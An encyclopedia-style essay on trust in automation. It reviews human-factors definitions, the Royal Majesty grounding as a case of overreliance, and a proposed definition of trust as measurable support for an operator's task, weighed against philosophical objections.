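# Trust in automation as support for the operator's task

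## Automation, operators and the ordinary account of trust

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers ask, for example, why a crew leaves an autopilot engaged when it should take over, or why mill workers refuse a controller that could have helped them. Most explain such behavior by the person's trust in the machine, a state of mind they usually measure with a questionnaire. A less common definition of trust is based on whether the automation makes the operator's tasks easier to do well. The usual account has about fifty years of research behind it and supplies most of the vocabulary needed to discuss the subject.

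### What automation leaves the operator to do

Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person previously carried out or could carry out. The function may be physical, such as opening a valve, but Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, also includes technology that selects data, transforms information or makes decisions. They take four types of automation from earlier work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The type affects whether the operator can watch the automation work before she relies on it. If a device highlights possible targets on a screen, she can compare them with the raw picture without depending on the device, but she cannot watch a controller run a pump until she lets it run the pump.

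Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own course of action within a task, without step-by-step instruction. A dishwasher automates a chore but has almost no autonomy. A software agent told to find out why a website is slow has much more, because it chooses which records to read and which tests to run.

The operator is the person who uses or supervises the automation and is responsible for the task. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a computer handles the moment-to-moment control and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. This removes most of the steady manual work and leaves the operator to monitor the system, judge whether what she sees is normal, and take over when it is not.

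People are not especially good at monitoring. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) traces the study of vigilance to Mackworth's research in the Second World War on why operators looking for submarines missed weak signals towards the end of a watch. Later studies, some of which measured blood flow in the brain, found that staying alert for a rare signal is hard mental work, even when the person looks idle. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures. People who also had other tasks and were watching highly reliable automation did worse, and so did experienced pilots under the same conditions.

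Taking over from the automation is also difficult. An operator who seldom does the job by hand gets little practice at it, and she is needed in the situations the automation could not handle.

### Two definitions of trust

No operator can check everything a complex system does, and doing so would remove much of the reason for automating the task. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of automation when a complete understanding of it is impractical. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when she faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

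A widely used definition of trust comes from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. The truster is willing because she expects the other party to take a particular action that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

Both definitions have a mental part and a part that concerns the task. In Lee and See's, the attitude is mental and the help towards a goal is the task, while uncertainty and vulnerability describe the circumstances in which the person has to do the task. In Mayer's, the willingness and the expectation are mental, and the action that matters to the truster is the task. In both, the task enters only as what the attitude is about. On Lee and See's definition, an operator who holds the attitude trusts the machine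 even if it has never helped her. An operator who gets excellent help from a machine still does not trust it if she expects it to fail her tomorrow.

The two definitions place trust at different stages between belief and behaviour. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude. They argue that calling it an intention or a behaviour would confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. They also insist that this willingness is not yet an act, because a person takes a risk only by acting on it.

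Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to trust in a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition, a limit that later writers on machines have tended to overlook. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, nonetheless credits them with a definition about willingness to be vulnerable to "the actions of a machine". Lee and See address the difficulty more directly, conceding that automation has no intentions but arguing that its designers built it for a purpose and that people readily attribute motives to a machine, especially one that talks. This is a fair defence of applying the word "trust" to machines, but it means that an operator who trusts a machine in the full sense is partly trusting its designers, whom she has never met.

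Mayer and colleagues point out that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "trust them to do what?", and their point applies readily to machines.

### Five terms in one control room

Several terms are close in meaning to trust, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. An operator works nights in the control room of a chemical plant. When the pressure in a line drifts out of range, she has to find the cause, which might be a blocked filter, a sticking valve, or a broken sensor on a line that is working normally. A fault-diagnosis aid reads the same instruments. It displays the most likely cause and a check that would confirm it, and it can run the whole series of checks unattended if she chooses.

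The operator's trust is her attitude towards the aid. She expects it to help her find faults, though she cannot be certain it will, and a wrong diagnosis could ruin a batch or hurt someone. The number she circles on a researcher's rating scale is her reported trust.

Trustworthiness is a property of the aid. It covers how often the displayed cause is right, for which faults, and what happens when a sensor fails, none of which depends on the operator. Usage in the literature is looser. Sheridan finds no agreed definition of trust, and notes that some papers treat trustworthiness as an objective function of the machine while others use the word for a person's judgement.

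Reliance is observable behaviour. She consults the aid, accepts the displayed cause and sends a technician to the valve. She can do this without trusting the aid. If the plant's rules oblige her to try its first suggestion before anything else, she may follow it every time and still think it worthless. Mayer and colleagues describe the same thing between people, in an employee who distrusts a colleague but cooperates with him because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. She may also trust the aid completely but not use it, because the pressure is climbing too fast for her to call it up or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

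Compliance is acting on an alert, prompt or recommendation, as when an operator goes to look after an aid sounds an alarm. Some researchers, following work by Meyer in 2001, contrast compliance with a narrower kind of reliance, in which the operator takes no action as long as the system indicates that all is well. False alarms give the operator reason to stop complying, while missed faults make it dangerous to rely on the aid's silence.

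An operator delegates when she hands over a task on her own initiative, as when she leaves the cooling circuit to the aid so that she can attend to the reactor. An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, suggests that people delegate to machines on somewhat different grounds than to colleagues. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Those who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more willing to delegate to the supposed colleague, but this belief did not affect how willing they were to delegate to the machine. One possible explanation is that people feel they share responsibility when they delegate to a colleague but keep it themselves when they delegate to a machine.

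### Misuse, disuse and the *Royal Majesty*

Operators can rely on automation when they should not, or fail to rely on it when they should. Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, call these errors misuse and disuse. Misuse usually happens because an assumption behind the automation's use has failed unnoticed. The operator misuses the aid if she accepts "blocked filter" for a kind of fault that it cannot recognise. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when she switches the aid off after one embarrassing false alarm and then spends forty minutes hunting for a fault that it would have found at once. Lee and See's example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

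Their best example of misuse is a ship grounding, described most fully in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver. About an hour out, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated. As designed, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and so misses any sideways push from wind and sea. It chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it went on steering by the estimates while the ship drifted west-southwest.

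The watch officers' remaining job was to see that the equipment worked and that the ship kept to its track. Every hour they plotted the position on a chart, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with the autopilot. To detect bad position data, they also depended on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver and the autopilot were both calculating from the same speed and compass inputs, their positions could hardly differ. An independent radio receiver, the Loran-C, gave the correct position when the master checked it after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the GPS and Loran-C positions.

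Near the coast, the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without sighting it. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck well to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours according to the NTSB, or 24 according to Lee and See.

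The officers relied on the automated bridge on the assumption that its positions came from satellites, and they kept relying on it for more than a day after that stopped being true. Wang and Pinto's survey uses the term "mode confusion" for this kind of mismatch between an operator's mental picture of a machine and its actual state. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first, followed by the company's training, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The finding of overreliance describes the officers' conduct. Nobody had measured their trust, so anyone who uses it to explain the grounding has to infer it from what they did and what they said afterwards.

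That inference is plausible but needs care. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. The officers' trust may have suited the receiver's usual record quite well, but it lacked temporal specificity, Lee and See's term for the tendency of trust to follow a machine's capability from moment to moment.

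### From Sheridan and Muir to three grounds of trust

The study of trust in machines grew out of research on supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from 1975 onwards that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. In an early paper on military command systems, he proposed seven attributes, which he revisited in 2019: reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, explication of intent (the machine shows the user what it will do next), familiarity and dependence. He counts the last two as attributes of the user and the rest as properties of the machine. Usefulness is closest to the operator's work. He describes it as the ability to do what is most important, for example in trading benefits against costs.

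In the 1980s, Muir drew on a psychological theory that partners in a couple first find each other predictable, then dependable, and only later have faith in each other. Muir expected trust in automation to grow through similar stages. Early experiments on automatic process control, as Wang and Pinto summarise them, showed that trust comes in degrees and that brief errors can reduce it even when they do the system no lasting harm. But when Muir and Moray tested the stages in 1996, the order was different. Faith was important at the start, and dependability and predictability followed.

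Lee and See explain the reversal by dropping the idea that trust develops in stages. Trust grows instead from whatever information is available. An operator new to a machine has no record of its behaviour, but she may well have a manual that explains its purpose. Lee and See sort such information into the three kinds that Lee and Moray distinguished in 1992.

Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. In the control room, an example would be that nineteen of the aid's last twenty diagnoses were right. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. If the operator knows that the aid compares each reading with a model of the plant in steady running, she can work out that it will work less well during start-up. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether they intended it for the present use. An aid built to diagnose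 leaks and blockages may be no use for an electrical fault. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person. The match between purpose and benevolence is the loosest, because any goodwill belongs to the designers.

According to Lee and See, trust tends to be more volatile when it rests on only one of these grounds than when it rests on several. On the *Royal Majesty*, the chief officer could judge the system by about 30 months of its performance, while the second officer had stood watch alone for less than three weeks. Neither seems to have known enough about the system's process. The NTSB thought the watch officers probably did not know why their position alarm could fail to sound.

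Performance is the ground for trust closest to the operator's task, because Lee and See tie it to the machine's ability to achieve her goals. But they still treat it as evidence from which she forms an attitude. An aid's record of nineteen right answers out of twenty doesn't show whether she would have found the same faults as quickly without it.

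## Trust defined by support for the operator's task

Under the task-based definition of trust, an operator trusts a machine to the extent that her task is easier to do well with it than without it. The definition does not depend on her feelings about the machine, so some would refuse to call it trust. No published text appears to state the definition outright. The version below draws on several accounts that come close, and the formula that makes it exact is this reference's own.

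### The closest published wordings

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) perhaps comes closest to defining trust by support for the operator's task. Its paraphrase of Lee and See's definition says that trust involves believing that machines can "facilitate the achievement of specific objectives". "Facilitate" suggests easier work more strongly than Lee and See's own word, "help", but the paper is still describing a belief about machines rather than the support they provide.

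In *Ch3 Automation*, a chapter of design requirements, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states that the relation between a decision aid and the user's tasks must be clear, because the user needs to see how the aid "facilitates the completion of the necessary task". This is a rule for designers, not a definition of trust. It also concerns whether the user can see how the aid helps, which may be clear even when the aid helps very little.

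*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a study of power-grid operators, reports from earlier work that researchers can measure "trust factors" through the performance of the human, the machine or the whole team. This comes close to defining trust by support for the operator's task, but the paper uses Lee and See's definition of trust, so performance is at most a sign of trust.

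Other researchers focus on behaviour rather than on trust as an attitude. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, argue for studying what operators do with automation, because the same level of trust can lead to different ways of using it. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how machines can give their users grounds for trust, similarly concludes that designers should aim their assurances at users' behaviour. In one experiment it describes, pilots could step in when they thought they could perform better than a fully autonomous system. The system's reliability affected the outcome of the experiment but had no measurable effect on the trust the pilots reported.

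Behaviour is easier to observe than an attitude, but it doesn't show how well the work went. An operator who accepts every diagnosis from the fault-finding aid may be clearing faults sooner than before, or she may be sending technicians to the wrong valve. Drnec and colleagues care about behaviour largely because it affects "joint system performance", or how well the person and the machine perform together. The task-based definition uses that performance directly and subtracts what the person could have achieved without the machine.

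### An exact statement

In full, an operator trusts automation, for a particular task and under particular conditions, to the extent that having it improves the task compared with a stated baseline, all costs counted. This improvement is task support, or S:

S = E[V with automation] − E[V without]

V is the value of one run of the task, such as tracing and clearing one pressure fault. E is the expected value, the average over the situations the operator meets, weighted by how often each occurs. "Without" refers to the baseline, which in the simplest case is the operator working alone. If S is positive, the automation supports her task. If S is zero, she would do equally well without it, and if S is negative, she would do better without it.

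V is the quality of the result, for example whether the operator saved the batch and kept everyone safe, minus the time taken, the workload, and what it takes to check the machine's output and recover from its errors. All of these need a common unit, such as money or minutes of lost production, and nothing should be counted twice. Ten minutes spent confirming a diagnosis, for example, should count as either time or checking, but not both. Workload is the hardest to convert. Researchers often measure it by asking operators to rate it, so the task-based definition still relies partly on questionnaires. If people cannot agree on a conversion, they can compare the components separately, but that comparison is conclusive only when the automation improves some components and worsens none.

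How much each component should count depends on the job. Sheridan gives the example of a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown, where statistical reliability is critical and almost nothing else about the machine matters to the people around it. A buyer, by contrast, may find an espresso machine gaudy and return it even though it works well. Evaluators should set the weight of each component before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose weights that favour a machine they have already bought.

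S starts from the results of the task and does not describe how a person's trust rises and falls. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* covers models that do. According to Sheridan, such models tend to start from people's decisions to trust or distrust a machine, or from their ratings on a scale.

The definition has to refer to a particular operator because the same machine helps some people more than others. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* describes an experiment in which people made decisions unaided and then with automation that was 80 per cent reliable. They were slower and less accurate when the automation was wrong than when it was right, and the size of this difference varied between two groups sorted by their version of a gene for an enzyme that acts on dopamine. Single-gene findings like this one often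 fail to replicate, but experience is a plainer reason to expect operators to differ. Someone who can recognise a sticking valve from the shape of a pressure curve gains less from an aid than a trainee does.

The task also has to be specified carefully, because the fault-finding aid can have positive support for one task and negative support for another with the same software and sensors. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes cooperative tasks, such as working with a decision aid, from delegative ones, such as riding in a self-driving car. In a cooperative task the user decides case by case whether to use the machine, while in a delegative task the user has to accept or reject it as a whole. The fault-finding aid can be used either way. When it only displays a likely cause, the operator can catch a wrong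 diagnosis by checking it. When it runs the whole series of checks unattended, its mistakes may go straight into the result.

Conditions include the state of the plant, the time available and whatever else the operator has to do. The average should cover the situations she meets, which may differ from those in the maker's tests, and it should include rare disasters. The automated bridge of the *Royal Majesty* may have saved its officers work on every voyage until the one on which the ship ran aground. Whether its support was positive over its whole service depends on how often such failures happen and how often officers navigating without it would have run aground, and one grounding is not enough to estimate either rate.

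"With automation" means with the automation available and the operator using it as she really would. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) reports that one pilot, in a study of trust in automation, thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its advantage. Those pilots would get no support from it afterwards, even if it would have kept working well. Engineers can also estimate how much support operators would get if they used the system as well as possible. Better training or a better display could recover roughly the difference between that estimate and S.

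### Why a reliable machine can make the work worse

The aid names the likely cause of a fault, while the operator's task is to bring the line back to normal safely. She has to notice the drift before the aid gives a diagnosis, then decide whether to believe it, choose a repair and brief the technician. She does all this while watching the rest of the plant, and she is responsible for the outcome. Engineers can make the aid more accurate without making any of this easier.

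An aid that is nearly always right can still give the operator negative support. If the plant's rules require her to confirm each diagnosis, and confirming one takes as long as finding the fault by hand, the aid only adds the work of reading its display. Its support can also be negative if it is right about the faults she recognises at a glance but wrong about those that puzzle her. Its high score then comes from help she did not need, and its few errors mislead her when she most needs help.

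Alarms cause a similar problem. Drnec and colleagues report that when false alarms are frequent, people spend critical time and attention verifying an alarm before they respond. The relevant measure for the operator is an alarm's positive predictive value, the probability that there is a hazard when the alarm sounds. Drnec and colleagues cite research that associates values below 0.75 with excessive time spent monitoring the automation. A detector that seldom misreads the instruments can still fall well below 0.75 if real faults are rare, because a few errors among thousands of normal readings can outnumber the faults. The operator may then spend much of her shift investigating false alarms, even though the detector is highly accurate overall.

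Some harms of automation appear only after months of use. The FAA chapter requires that users have an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. An operator who has only had to watch a faultless machine will be less aware of its state when she has to take over. A trial lasting one afternoon would measure the work the machine saved her but miss most of this harm.

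A fairly unreliable machine can still have positive support. Drnec and colleagues put the limit at an error rate of about 30 per cent, below which most people go on using automation and benefit from it, as long as the errors are predictable and the rate is steady. This is only a rough guide, because the consequences of an error depend on the task. An operator who can see in two seconds that a suggested cause is absurd may benefit from an aid that is wrong quite often. The same error rate would be intolerable in a controller that opened and closed the valves itself.

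### The choice of baseline

The same automation can look excellent or useless depending on the baseline. Suppose a plant's operators traced faults with a printed chart before they got a diagnostic aid. The aid may save a great deal of time compared with working from memory but none compared with using the chart, because the chart already lists the same causes in a sensible order. A manager deciding whether to buy the aid needs the comparison with the chart, while the comparison with memory is better for measuring how much the plant gains from having any diagnostic tool at all.

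The baseline can also be the machine alone, with the aid diagnosing the fault and ordering the repair unchecked. Subtracting its results from those of the operator and aid together shows what the operator contributes. Her contribution may be negative if she keeps overruling correct diagnoses, which would be a reason to change her role or training. The aid might still be helping her, since she might do even worse without it. In many jobs, running the machine alone is not an option because someone has to answer for the result.

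Experiments often compare people's performance with more and less automation. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), participants remotely guided a robot along a set path and followed the path more accurately when the robot had more autonomy. They reported their trust separately, in a questionnaire. The gain in accuracy is evidence about the quality part of V, but it counts as support only if it outweighs any extra time, effort or checking.

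Evaluators can also give each operator her own baseline. *Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, an unsigned and undated web page, describes a driving experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory that did this. The researchers first measured how well each participant drove. An algorithm then used that measurement and the current driving conditions to judge whether the participant's choice to use or not use the automated driving assistant was the best one. If it was not, a visual signal prompted a change. The page reports that when participants followed the signal, joint performance rose and their workload fell, but it gives no figures. It also calls the level of trust at any moment "irrelevant to joint system performance", which is a much stronger claim than the experiment, as described, could support.

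A baseline can also shift over the years. An operator who has used the aid for a long time may have lost some of her skill at tracing faults by hand. If evaluators measure the aid's support against what she can do alone today, that support will have grown, even though the aid has not improved and the plant is worse off whenever the aid breaks down. They can avoid this by using her performance before the aid arrived as the baseline, or that of a colleague who has kept in practice.

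### Precedents in Sheridan, Castelfranchi and Falcone, and Taddeo

Usefulness and dependence are the closest of Sheridan's seven attributes to task support. Usefulness, like V, weighs benefits against costs. Sheridan links it to what other researchers call directability, the human supervisor's ability to control the automation, so for him usefulness depends partly on what the operator can get the machine to do. He defines dependence as the user's dependence on the automation "as compared to other ways of doing the given task". He also holds that all seven attributes are objectively measurable, at least in principle.

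But Sheridan does not combine the attributes into a single measure of benefit. Usefulness is one of seven, and he treats it as a property of the machine, whereas task support depends on the machine, the operator and the task together. Dependence, another of the seven, is not a benefit either, because an operator may depend heavily on the aid when it is much better than the alternatives or when nobody has maintained them. Most of his other attributes are better understood as causes of support. For instance, an understandable aid is quicker to check, and a robust one helps in more of the situations the operator meets. Sheridan's definition of trust also leaves out the benefit. He describes trust as a person's propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability and still use the automation, measured by what she says she intends or by what she does.

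Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as a complex structure of beliefs and goals, relative to a task and the goal it serves. An operator might trust the aid to find a leak so that she can restart the line, but not trust it with an electrical fault. The task-based definition also ties trust to a particular task and goal. Their related paper, *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact), treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust and works up to trust between people. Their account therefore fits machines more easily than that of Mayer and colleagues, who limit trust to parties that seem to act with volition.

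The main difference is that Castelfranchi and Falcone locate trust in the mind of the person who trusts. They call it a bet, and a person can bet on bad information. S is more like the true odds, which stay the same whether or not anyone knows them. Their 2000 paper also criticises economics and game theory for a view of trust that is merely "quantitative and opaque". They do not object to quantifying trust, since *Principles of trust for MAS* derives a measure of trust from its mental ingredients. But some of their criticism also applies to S, because a single figure does not show whether the aid helped by being accurate or by being quick. Reporting the components of V alongside the total would show this but would still leave out the operator's reasons, which Castelfranchi and Falcone regard as the substance of trust.

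Taddeo (2017), in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, calls trust "a facilitator of interactions" among people, artificial agents or a mixture of the two. She considers trust a property of other relations, such as communication or delegation, rather than a relation in its own right. Trust changes how those relations work. In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed for the day. The relation here is communication, and because Bob trusts Alice, he looks for another shop without walking down the road to check.

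In the control room, trust of this kind would let the operator act on a diagnosis without running the confirming check. V reflects the reduced checking, so trust in Taddeo's sense can be one cause of task support. But it can also reduce support. If Alice wrongly tells Bob that the store is closed, his trust makes the conversation easier but his shopping longer. For Taddeo, trust makes an interaction easier, whereas under the task-based definition, trust is the help that the automation gives the operator with her work.

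Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who follow Taddeo's earlier analysis, come closer to the formula because they include an expected gain. They define trust as one party's decision to delegate to another something that matters for achieving a goal, at some risk and in the expectation of gaining by it. Either party can be a machine. If the truster is a program, its designers may write the expected gain explicitly into the source code, and the program could well be computing an estimate of S. That estimate can still be wrong, because it rests on expectations and S depends on how the work actually goes. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that good outcomes encourage the truster to keep trusting. Without a baseline, though, good outcomes are weak evidence of support. An operator who finds every fault cleared after handing it to the aid will probably hand over the next one too, even if she used to clear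 them sooner by hand.

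## Whether support for a task counts as trust

An aid that saves an operator time on every shift is worth having, whatever she thinks of it. On the task-based definition, that saving is also her trust in it. A defender could argue for this in three steps:

1. In operations, trust matters because of its effect on the work.
2. What operators report about their trust is an imperfect sign of that effect.
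3. So researchers should define trust by the effect.

### From the effect of trust to its definition

A plant buys a diagnostic aid to clear faults, and its managers care about the operators' trust because too much or too little could lead to worse results. Trust between people has other kinds of value. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) points out that people who gain from trusting someone need not be trusting them for that reason.

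Even at work, performance is not all that matters. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes the example of an opaque AI that selects targets in war. The AI could do this capably and reliably without anyone learning anything about its moral characteristics. The paper draws on Malle and Ullman's research into how people use words connected with trust. They separate performance trust (reliable, capable) from moral trust (sincere, ethical), and with machines people care more about performance. An evaluator can include some of the moral considerations in the description of the task, for instance by defining it as hitting only lawful targets. The first premise therefore holds for choosing and designing equipment, as long as the value placed on the task includes everything that matters about the work.

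Some evidence supports the second premise. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud while evaluating answers from AI systems and from people. The students tended to trust the human experts more but rely on the AI more. One student respected the teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided them so as not to bother them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or exploring what it can do.

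But this evidence is about use, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that use does not show whether people were right to accept the advice. Asking the AI may have helped or hindered the students' learning. The second premise is plausible, but only studies that record both reports and results can establish it.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, sleep matters to an airline because rested pilots fly better, and pilots' reports of their sleep are an imperfect sign of how they will fly. But sleep is not the same thing as good flying, since a pilot can fly well on coffee without having slept. The premises support only the conclusion that an airline that cares about how well its pilots fly should measure their flying.

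The argument is also inconsistent with its own premise. If trust matters because of its effect on the work, then trust causes that effect and must be distinct from it. Defining trust as the effect turns the premise into the claim that the effect matters because of itself. An engineer who accepted this definition could not explain a good night's work by saying that the operator trusted the aid, since that would only repeat that the aid had helped.

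A defender can save the argument by dropping the claim about what trust is and adding the practical premise that people who choose and design automation need to measure what their decisions depend on, and that "trust" is a convenient name for it. The conclusion is then an operational definition of what engineers will measure when they use the word, which can be useful or misleading but not false.

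Philosophers also sometimes define a concept for a limited purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Meena Krishnamurthy defines distrust as the confident belief that others will not act justly, in order to explain how distrust can move people to resist tyranny. Jason D'Cruz objects that people can distrust a salesperson at the door without predicting that he will do anything wrong. According to the entry, this counts against Krishnamurthy's account only if it needs to cover such cases to serve its purpose. Engineers can answer many counterexamples to the task-based definition in the same way. But Krishnamurthy still defines distrust as a belief, which is much closer to ordinary usage than the task-based definition is.

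The operational definition is hard to rule out by appealing to the real meaning of "trust". Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, notes that philosophers have found no analysis that fits everyone's intuitions. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, thinks attempts to say what the attitude of trust consists in have led to merely linguistic debates. Some definitions are still better than others, and *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) sets a sensible standard. Engineers must be able to design to a definition and use it to measure trust accurately and repeatably, and the definition must respect the richness of the original idea. The paper compares operational definitions to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding detail. Defining trust as support for the operator's task does fairly well on design and measurement, and the main objections concern what it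 leaves out of the original idea.

### Support as a property of the system in use

The Stanford entry calls trust an attitude, and support is not one. Support therefore looks like trustworthiness, or plain usefulness, under another name.

The best reply is that support depends on the operator and the task as well as the machine. Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation too, "A trusts B to do X". This shows that support isn't a fixed property of the machine, but not that it is trust. An antibiotic also helps a particular patient with a particular infection, but it helps just as much whether or not the patient trusts it, even if the patient is unconscious.

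Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, argues that trust is primarily a feature of how people behave and only secondarily an attitude. This helps the defender a little, because trust would then not have to start in the mind. But trusting behaviour is still something the truster does, and a task can be supported while the person does nothing, as with the unconscious patient.

The task-based definition fails here as a claim about what trust is. Support is better understood as a good reason to trust, because an operator who knows that the aid improves her work has grounds for relying on it. The definition still works as an operational definition, since engineers can accept the objection, call the quantity "task support" and measure the same thing as before. The new name would also prevent a misunderstanding, because a manager who reads that the operators trust the aid will assume that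 they are confident in it and may never ask them whether they are.

### Vulnerability before the result is known

Suppose an operator sees pressure rising and an automated aid offers a diagnosis. If she trusts the diagnosis, she acts on it before she knows whether it is right and accepts that a mistake could hurt someone. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) finds this acceptance of vulnerability in definitions of trust from several disciplines. Support does not require her to accept vulnerability. If the aid's makers could guarantee that every diagnosis was right, the aid would give her the most support, but according to the Stanford entry, she would not need to trust it.

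Trust and task support also differ in how checking affects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past a certain point, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust that person. Checking an aid reduces its support for the task only by taking time. An operator who compares every diagnosis with three instruments hardly trusts the aid, but it still supports her if getting and checking the diagnoses takes less time than searching by hand.

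A defender can reply that support is an expected value, so it exists before tonight's result is known and reflects what the operator stands to lose. This answers the complaint about timing but does not address acceptance, because people often face risks they have never heard of and so have not accepted.

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* adds that vulnerability is more than risk, because a machine's failure has personal consequences for the people who work with it, and their worry is itself a harm. Some philosophers would object even if an evaluator counted this worry among the task's drawbacks. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) sets out a relational view of ethics, on which calculated risk and probability cannot capture trust because trust rests on moral relationships. When people use AI, these relationships include indirect ones with its developers, the organisations that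 deploy it, and lawmakers.

The defender could add the missing parts and say that an operator trusts the aid when she expects it to support her and accepts the risk of being wrong. That definition is reasonable, but it is nearly the same as Lee and See's and loses most of what set the task-based definition apart.

The objection also limits how engineers can use the operational definition. They can estimate support after a trial, but the operator can rely only on her expectations while she is working. To predict what she will do, engineers still have to find out what she expects.

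### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People who trust others depend on their good will, so those others can betray them, "or at least" let them down. Mere reliance does not involve this dependence. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies this distinction to robots. It argues that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot cannot strictly betray anyone, and people who count on one are relying on a tool.

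If this objection succeeds, it counts against every account of trust in machines. Lee and See's attitude definition would fail too, and questionnaires about trust in automation would be measuring something else. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer the attitude definition to the task-based one.

Several philosophers think people can trust objects. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people really trust a ladder to hold their weight. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in people, objects and surroundings that comes before any justified belief about them. Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, proposes that people first empathise with a machine as if it had a mind, then come to trust it through a history of dealing with it.

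Stout denies that betrayal is the test of trust. In one example from *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a goalkeeper trusts a defender to stop the ball at the near post. If the defender fails, the goalkeeper may feel let down but not betrayed. For Stout, trusting means relying on someone within a joint enterprise, and betrayal is possible only where the enterprise depends on loyalty. This account gives only limited support to the idea of trusting machines, because it is doubtful that a diagnostic aid can be a partner in a joint enterprise. *The Metaphysics of Trust* explains talk of trusting a branch by reference to trust between collaborators, which it treats as the central kind.

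Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the reply best suited to machines. It describes a form of trust that consists in not questioning whether something will do its job. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb. A beginner may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry about hers, so she climbs less efficiently. People also say that the ground betrayed them in an earthquake, or that their memory did. Nguyen thinks they say this because they had made these things part of their own agency. He rejects the objection that anger at a failed product is really anger at its manufacturer, because a climber with an old rope needs to know how much wear it has had, and the manufacturer's intentions won't tell her that.

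On this account, trust could improve the work because an operator who has stopped worrying about the aid has more attention for the plant. The same kind of trust can also ruin the work, as it seems to have done on the *Royal Majesty*. In both cases, trust is the attitude that leads to the help or harm. None of these replies to the betrayal objection implies that trust is a benefit to the person who trusts.

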